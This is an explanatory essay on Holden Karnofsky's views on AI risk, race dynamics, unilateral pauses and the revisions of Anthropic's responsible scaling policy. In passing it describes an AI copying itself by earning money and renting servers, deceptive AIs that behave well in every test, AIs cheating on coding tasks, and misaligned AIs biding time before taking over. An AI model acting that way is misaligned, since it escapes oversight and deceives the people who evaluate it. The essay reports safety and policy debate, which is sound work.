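Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind debated related questions in November 2026. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that they disagreed over how well AIs that "swamp humans in population size and cognitive power" would treat us, and over how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. Like Karnofsky, Kokotajlo treats losing control and dying as separate outcomes. He said misaligned AIs would probably be in charge within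 a couple of years unless AI companies slowed down substantially. But when Patel suggested he thought AI was likely to kill everyone in the next few years, he replied that people would probably not all be dead in a couple of years.

Karnofsky felt more strongly about the other half of the common view. He said he would still work on AI full time if he knew that AIs would do exactly what people wanted. A ruler with terrible values could use obedient AIs to gain enormous power, and might not become any kinder afterwards. People might mistreat digital minds, or create minds that defended fixed beliefs without ever questioning them. Wiblin noted that some people use "aligned" for AI that follows the best possible values. Karnofsky used it for AI that does what its user would want if the user knew everything the AI knew. Such a user might still want something cruel.

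### The four-part playbook

Karnofsky recommended work in four areas, and thought that partial progress in any of them would be useful.

**Alignment research** was meant to make AIs do what people intended and to show where existing methods failed. Karnofsky most wanted to see what he called threat assessment. Researchers would deliberately create a misaligned AI that was too weak to do serious harm, then try possible remedies on it, much as cancer researchers give mice cancer to test treatments.

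**Standards and monitoring** were meant to stop dangerous AI, whoever built it. If tests found early signs of danger in one model, its developer would not train a bigger one. ARC Evals, the group now called METR, had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself without help, for example by earning money online and renting a server. The group tentatively concluded that GPT-4 couldn't, but had not yet tried giving the model extra training for the task.

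Standards could also make safety profitable. Drug companies have become good at clinical trials because they can't sell a drug without them, and AI companies might likewise invest in passing safety tests. Karnofsky worried most that careful companies would slow down while reckless ones raced ahead. He also found precise rules so hard to write that he suggested companies begin by publishing their own proposals, as they later did in responsible scaling policies.

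**A successful and careful AI company** could pay for safety research on the most capable models and influence regulation. If it built very powerful AI before its rivals, it could use that AI to work on safety rather than to move even faster. Karnofsky warned that such a company could also do great harm by giving everyone less time to prepare.

**Information security** was meant to stop anyone from stealing a model's weights (its parameters). A thief could run the model without paying to train it, or retrain it to remove its safety measures. Wiblin objected that a government could easily afford to spend even a billion dollars on the theft. Karnofsky replied that difficult operations often fail, and that a delay of a few months could matter a lot if AI was improving quickly.

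### Success without dignity

Yudkowsky had become so pessimistic that he suggested people aim to "die with dignity" by at least making a respectable attempt to survive. Karnofsky responded with a post called *Success without dignity*, arguing that humanity might handle AI very badly and still avoid a takeover. He divided his scenario into two stages.

In the first, developers build AIs that are roughly human-level and safe enough to use. Ordinary training might produce AIs that do what people intend, or AIs that would like to take over but cooperate because they are too weak. Karnofsky thought developers could improve the odds by not rewarding AIs for cheating, by trying hard to provoke bad behaviour before release, and by training some AIs to report problems in others.

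In the second stage, huge numbers of these AIs work on making more advanced AI safe. They might find a reliable method of alignment, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments agree to strict rules. In 2025 Karnofsky said a few months could yield "millions of person-years" of work. On his earlier estimate of 300 million copies, three months would yield about 75 million person-years, so a small fraction of the copies would be enough to produce millions.

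Karnofsky said there was "a lot to hate about this idea", and Wiblin joked that it meant asking AIs nobody trusted to make themselves trustworthy. The same workforce could speed up the development of more dangerous AI. Karnofsky replied that safety research wouldn't have to keep up for long if it produced one decisive result. People would still have to check that result. They can often measure whether a method stops a model from cheating on a programming task, but they wouldn't have such a clear signal when looking for a deceptive AI that behaves well in every test.

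In the original post he put the chance of avoiding a takeover at more than 10%, even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. 80,000 Hours summarised his 2025 view as roughly even odds of things going well even if people remained reckless. In the conversation he was a little more optimistic, saying there would probably be a happy ending even if humanity did a horrible job. The first estimate was a lower limit and covered only takeover, so the difference doesn't show how much his view changed.

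Karnofsky explained why he had become more hopeful. He had once seen predictions that AI would shoot past human intelligence almost as soon as it reached it. Instead, by July 2025, researchers had had more than two years to study models capable enough to be informative but not to take over. Companies were also making progress by training AIs on fairly short tasks, which gave the AIs little practice at accumulating power, though he expected those tasks to get longer.

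## Why Karnofsky joined Anthropic and how its scaling policy changed

Karnofsky's 2023 playbook included a successful and careful AI company, but he was not sure a company could be both. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had thought Anthropic might have to choose between dropping out of the race and behaving like everyone else in it. Six months into his job there, he believed the company was competing and still putting safety first, though he warned that this might not last.

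### What a frontier company can do

Karnofsky argued that some ways of reducing risk work much better for a company with the most powerful or popular models. One is to make safety measures so cheap that other companies copy them. He compared this to solar power, which needed a lot of subsidised research before it could compete with coal. His main example was Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into giving dangerous help. Anthropic had to get the filters to work, then make them cheap enough to be practical. Some other companies have since introduced similar filters against biological weapons, according to Anthropic (2026).

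An older, more disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Many companies now use it. Sceptics say that it spread because it made AI more useful, and that it did little for safety. Karnofsky mentioned this debate but did not try to settle it.

A company can also make responsibility an advantage in recruiting. If talented people prefer careful employers, rivals have to become more careful to hire them. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he encourages this. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

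Wiblin asked how Anthropic could keep up with its rivals while assigning staff to work they might skip. Karnofsky replied that many of Anthropic's best people had joined because they wanted to do that work. He agreed that fiercer competition might pressure the company into dropping it, and he did not know whether Anthropic would still be at the frontier in a few years.

Finally, a company can tell the public what its models do, even if its rivals don't. Anthropic built Clio, a system for studying how people use its AI while protecting their privacy. Karnofsky also thought that tests in which models behaved badly in fairly realistic settings were starting to put people on alert.

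Karnofsky did not think everyone who cared about AI safety should join Anthropic, and he praised the work of other organisations. He also did not ask people to trust the company. Wiblin said he felt duped by OpenAI, which he estimated had kept perhaps 40% of its early promises. Karnofsky would not discuss OpenAI, but said anyone who trusts an AI company because of a single pledge should expect disappointment. He advised people to judge an AI company on its whole record, or to trust none of them.

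### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Anthropic can do all this only if it keeps up with its rivals, and many people think joining the race is wrong in itself. They see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all the companies slowed down, but each company gains by going faster whatever the others do. In their view, a company that races is part of the problem, like someone who litters because everyone else does.

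Karnofsky agreed that racing would be wrong in that situation, but he did not think it was the real one, because too many of the people building AI do not want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and he suspected that others would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world in return for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history. He thought they would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, and would find it easier to hire people who want to win.

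He then imagined everyone who shares his fears staying away from AI companies. He expected progress to slow only slightly, because the investment and much of the talent would go to other people. He wanted AI to slow down, but thought slowing it this way would make things worse overall. He also rejected the idea that he should act as he would want everyone in his position to act, because his rivals were not reasoning as he was and would not follow his example.

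Wiblin suggested that the prisoner's dilemma might have been real around 2019 to 2021, when there were only a few companies and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky partly agreed. He thought a withdrawal would have gained more time then, but he doubted that people would have used it well.

Wiblin also wondered whether some leaders privately wanted to slow down. Karnofsky said this was not his impression, and he thought he knew a fair amount about what the main players said in different settings. He said he would be embarrassed if they all turned out to think this way, and astonished if Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China did.

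### Could a pause draw others in?

Rivals who would celebrate if Anthropic left for good might react differently if it stopped temporarily and invited them to do the same. This possibility was central to an argument that began in autumn 2026, when Scott Alexander published "Against SURA" (short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause, but objects to people who campaign mainly or only for companies to stop on their own.

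Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments. His second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously, according to a reply quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. His fallback is for the careful companies to build powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they can, then use their lead to make it safer. Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this is effectively the same as openly racing for dominance, because in both cases people who see themselves as the good guys speed up to build powerful AI before the bad guys do.

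In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a more limited pause than the one he thinks Alexander attacked. A frontier company would stop its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It would move the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If no other company paused, it would resume.

Alexander had suggested that companies would more readily agree to pause if others did. Irving doubts this, because each company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and companies don't usually act on evidence like that. A company that pauses alone can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects.

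Irving's plan addresses part of Karnofsky's argument, because a company that restarts when nobody follows loses some of its lead but doesn't leave the field to its rivals. The two still disagree about what a pause would achieve. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he was unsure about the danger, he would ask whether a pause would lead to serious regulation or just get the company laughed at. In February 2026 he expected ridicule. He also argued that the leader in a race is in the best position to propose a truce. That is a reason for Anthropic to stay ahead, but also a reason to think other companies might take a pause by Anthropic seriously.

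Mowshowitz objects that building something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, and that people need an extremely good reason to go on doing it. Karnofsky's prediction about how rivals would react cannot settle this moral objection.

### The slowdown statements of September 2026

In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to employees'. He also wanted democratic governments and the industry to control the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export limits.

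*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Musk, who runs SpaceX, both responded favourably. Karnofsky had said he would be astonished to find that Musk, among others, wished for a slowdown. But he had also warned that people who say they want to slow down may not mean it, and responding favourably to an essay requires very little sacrifice.

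About two weeks later, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Musk, Zuckerberg and Amodei were among the executives who met Trump, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies had shown that they could agree on common safety practices, but they had not agreed to slow down.

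By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei then proposed a law that would also require risk assessments and audits, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and control the pace of frontier development. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, but he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the offer was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed.

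The September statements weaken Karnofsky's claim that his rivals don't want to slow down. They do less to weaken his claim that one company's withdrawal would change little, because nobody tested that claim. He had also never thought voluntary restraint was enough. In 2025 he said the risk could not become really low until governments made everyone follow the same rules.

### If-then commitments

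Karnofsky's main attempt to prepare for such rules began in 2023. He saw that AI companies wanted to look responsible, and he worked with METR and the AI researcher Paul Christiano on a kind of promise the companies might be willing to make, called an if-then commitment. A company promises to have specific protections in place if a model reaches a specific dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could help an ordinary person make a biological weapon, the company would have to make the model hard to jailbreak or delay it. Companies publish these commitments in their responsible scaling policies (RSPs).

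Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he wanted companies to work harder on safety to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own targets, and that he wanted governments to have something to build on when they wrote regulations.

Karnofsky did not expect a company to stop while its rivals went ahead. METR's original proposal had an escape clause for that situation, which let a company continue if it believed the risk from its competitors was unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including pressing for government action. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

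### From the first policy to version 3.3

Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023. It grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

Anthropic's own version history (2026) records these changes:

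| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | More flexible rules; model tests every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
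| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; explicit statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over external review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Version 3.3 was still current at the start of July 2026.

Anthropic first put the ASL-3 protections into effect in May 2025, the same month it narrowed the security standard. It said it could no longer make a strong case that its models posed little risk of helping someone build a biological weapon. The policy had some of the effect Karnofsky wanted, because Anthropic developed better filters to comply with it.

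In the interview that July, he said RSPs had done significant good and significant harm. He thought some of the companies' commitments did not make sense. Several policies, for instance, emphasised protecting a model's weights from a lone terrorist, but anyone with the resources to steal, retrain and run a model would probably have an easier way to do harm. He was also surprised that people treated revisions as a betrayal. He had encouraged companies to publish an imperfect policy and improve it, as they do with their products.

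### What version 3.0 changed

Karnofsky started pushing for a rewrite of the scaling policy in February 2025 and led the work on it. The biggest change was dropping the commitment to pause development or deployment, even if no other company did, if Anthropic could not meet its own safety requirements. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but many readers understood the commitment as a firm promise.

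The higher safety levels were the immediate problem because they seemed to require Anthropic to protect its models from the most capable governments. Its leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. RAND, a research institute, described the strictest security standard in a report as "currently not possible" and said that meeting it would probably take help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years.

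This gave Anthropic a bad incentive. If its staff decided that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have to stop work at great cost, so they had a strong reason to decide that it hadn't, or that their protections were good enough. Karnofsky said he had felt this pressure, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions.

The evidence was ambiguous enough for such pressure to matter. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it wanted. Tests for biological risk were also inconclusive. Models passed most of the quick tests, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models came out before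 the trials ended.

The ambiguity also undermined one of the original hopes for RSPs, that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Although Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, it could not show that the risk was high.

Version 3.0 replaced the old system with four main elements:

- **Industry-wide recommendations** describe the protections Anthropic thinks every company would need. Anthropic now lists them separately from what it plans to do alone.
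- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap** gives Anthropic's own goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are not binding, but the company has promised to grade its progress in public.
- **Risk Reports**, published every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models and explain where its protections fall short of the recommendations.
- **External review** lets independent experts examine a Risk Report with few or no redactions. Version 3.0 required it only in certain circumstances, which the company's models had not yet reached, but trials had begun.

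By April, Anthropic had met two of its Roadmap goals by launching experimental projects on information security and finishing an internal report on data retention. Karnofsky argued that people work harder towards a difficult target they can reach than towards an impossible one, and compared this to a runner trying for a personal best instead of a world record. However, Anthropic chooses the targets and can revise them. The pressure on it comes mainly from embarrassment and comparison with other companies.

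### Was a promise broken?

Critics said people had relied on Anthropic's promise to stop, and that the company dropped it just as keeping it was about to require sacrifices. Wiblin could see why people had relied on it, since nothing else seemed likely to make companies pause. He had asked Nick Joseph, who works on training models at Anthropic, what would happen when the company could not meet its security requirements and its rivals pressed ahead. Joseph did not reply that Anthropic would carry on and that doing so was the true spirit of the policy.

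Karnofsky accepted in 2026 that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the wrong impression. But he wanted them to judge a revision by whether it reduced risk, and not to treat any loosening of the policy as dishonourable. He thought a commitment could do harm if the company had misjudged the future when making it. He also preferred to change the policy openly rather than wait until a dangerous model forced the company to decide.

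METR's escape clause supports Karnofsky's account of what RSPs were for, but people may still have lost something in the rewrite. Under that clause, a company that went ahead had to tell the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must explain in a Risk Report how its models and protections compare with its rivals' and what it has done to alert the public and governments. Karnofsky doubted that a dramatic warning would achieve much while the evidence was so unclear. People who supported Anthropic because they expected it to stop, or at least to give a warning, could reasonably feel let down.

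The results for regulation are mixed. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic partly credits RSPs for this. Karnofsky acknowledged that governments had not come close to requiring ambitious protections or a pause. He hoped they would find it easier to require practices that companies had already shown to be affordable. One critic had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, and was more disappointed that Karnofsky seemed to avoid responsibility for winning stronger regulation.

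### The family's stake in Anthropic

Karnofsky's arguments for staying in the race, against pausing alone and for loosening the RSP all favour Anthropic, which has made his family very rich. In the 2025 interview he said he worked there partly because his marriage meant he could not offer the neutrality that a nonprofit can.

That explains his choice of job, but it doesn't remove the bias. He was already married when he recommended building a careful AI company in the 2023 interview, so comparing his views before and after he joined Anthropic doesn't show whether bias influenced them.

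Listeners can check some of Karnofsky's claims. METR published its escape clause in 2023, and anyone can compare the versions of Anthropic's policy. His financial interest matters most for the claims listeners can't fully check. His belief that other leaders don't secretly want to slow down depends partly on private conversations, and his confidence in Anthropic depends partly on knowing its founders extremely well.

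In September 2026, as Anthropic prepared to list on the stock market, Karpf questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Since the listing that November, a pause could lose money for outside shareholders as well as the founders. The co-founders' pledge to give away most of their equity reduces what Karnofsky's family stands to keep, but he still has a reason to care about the share price, because a higher price also means more money for the causes they support.
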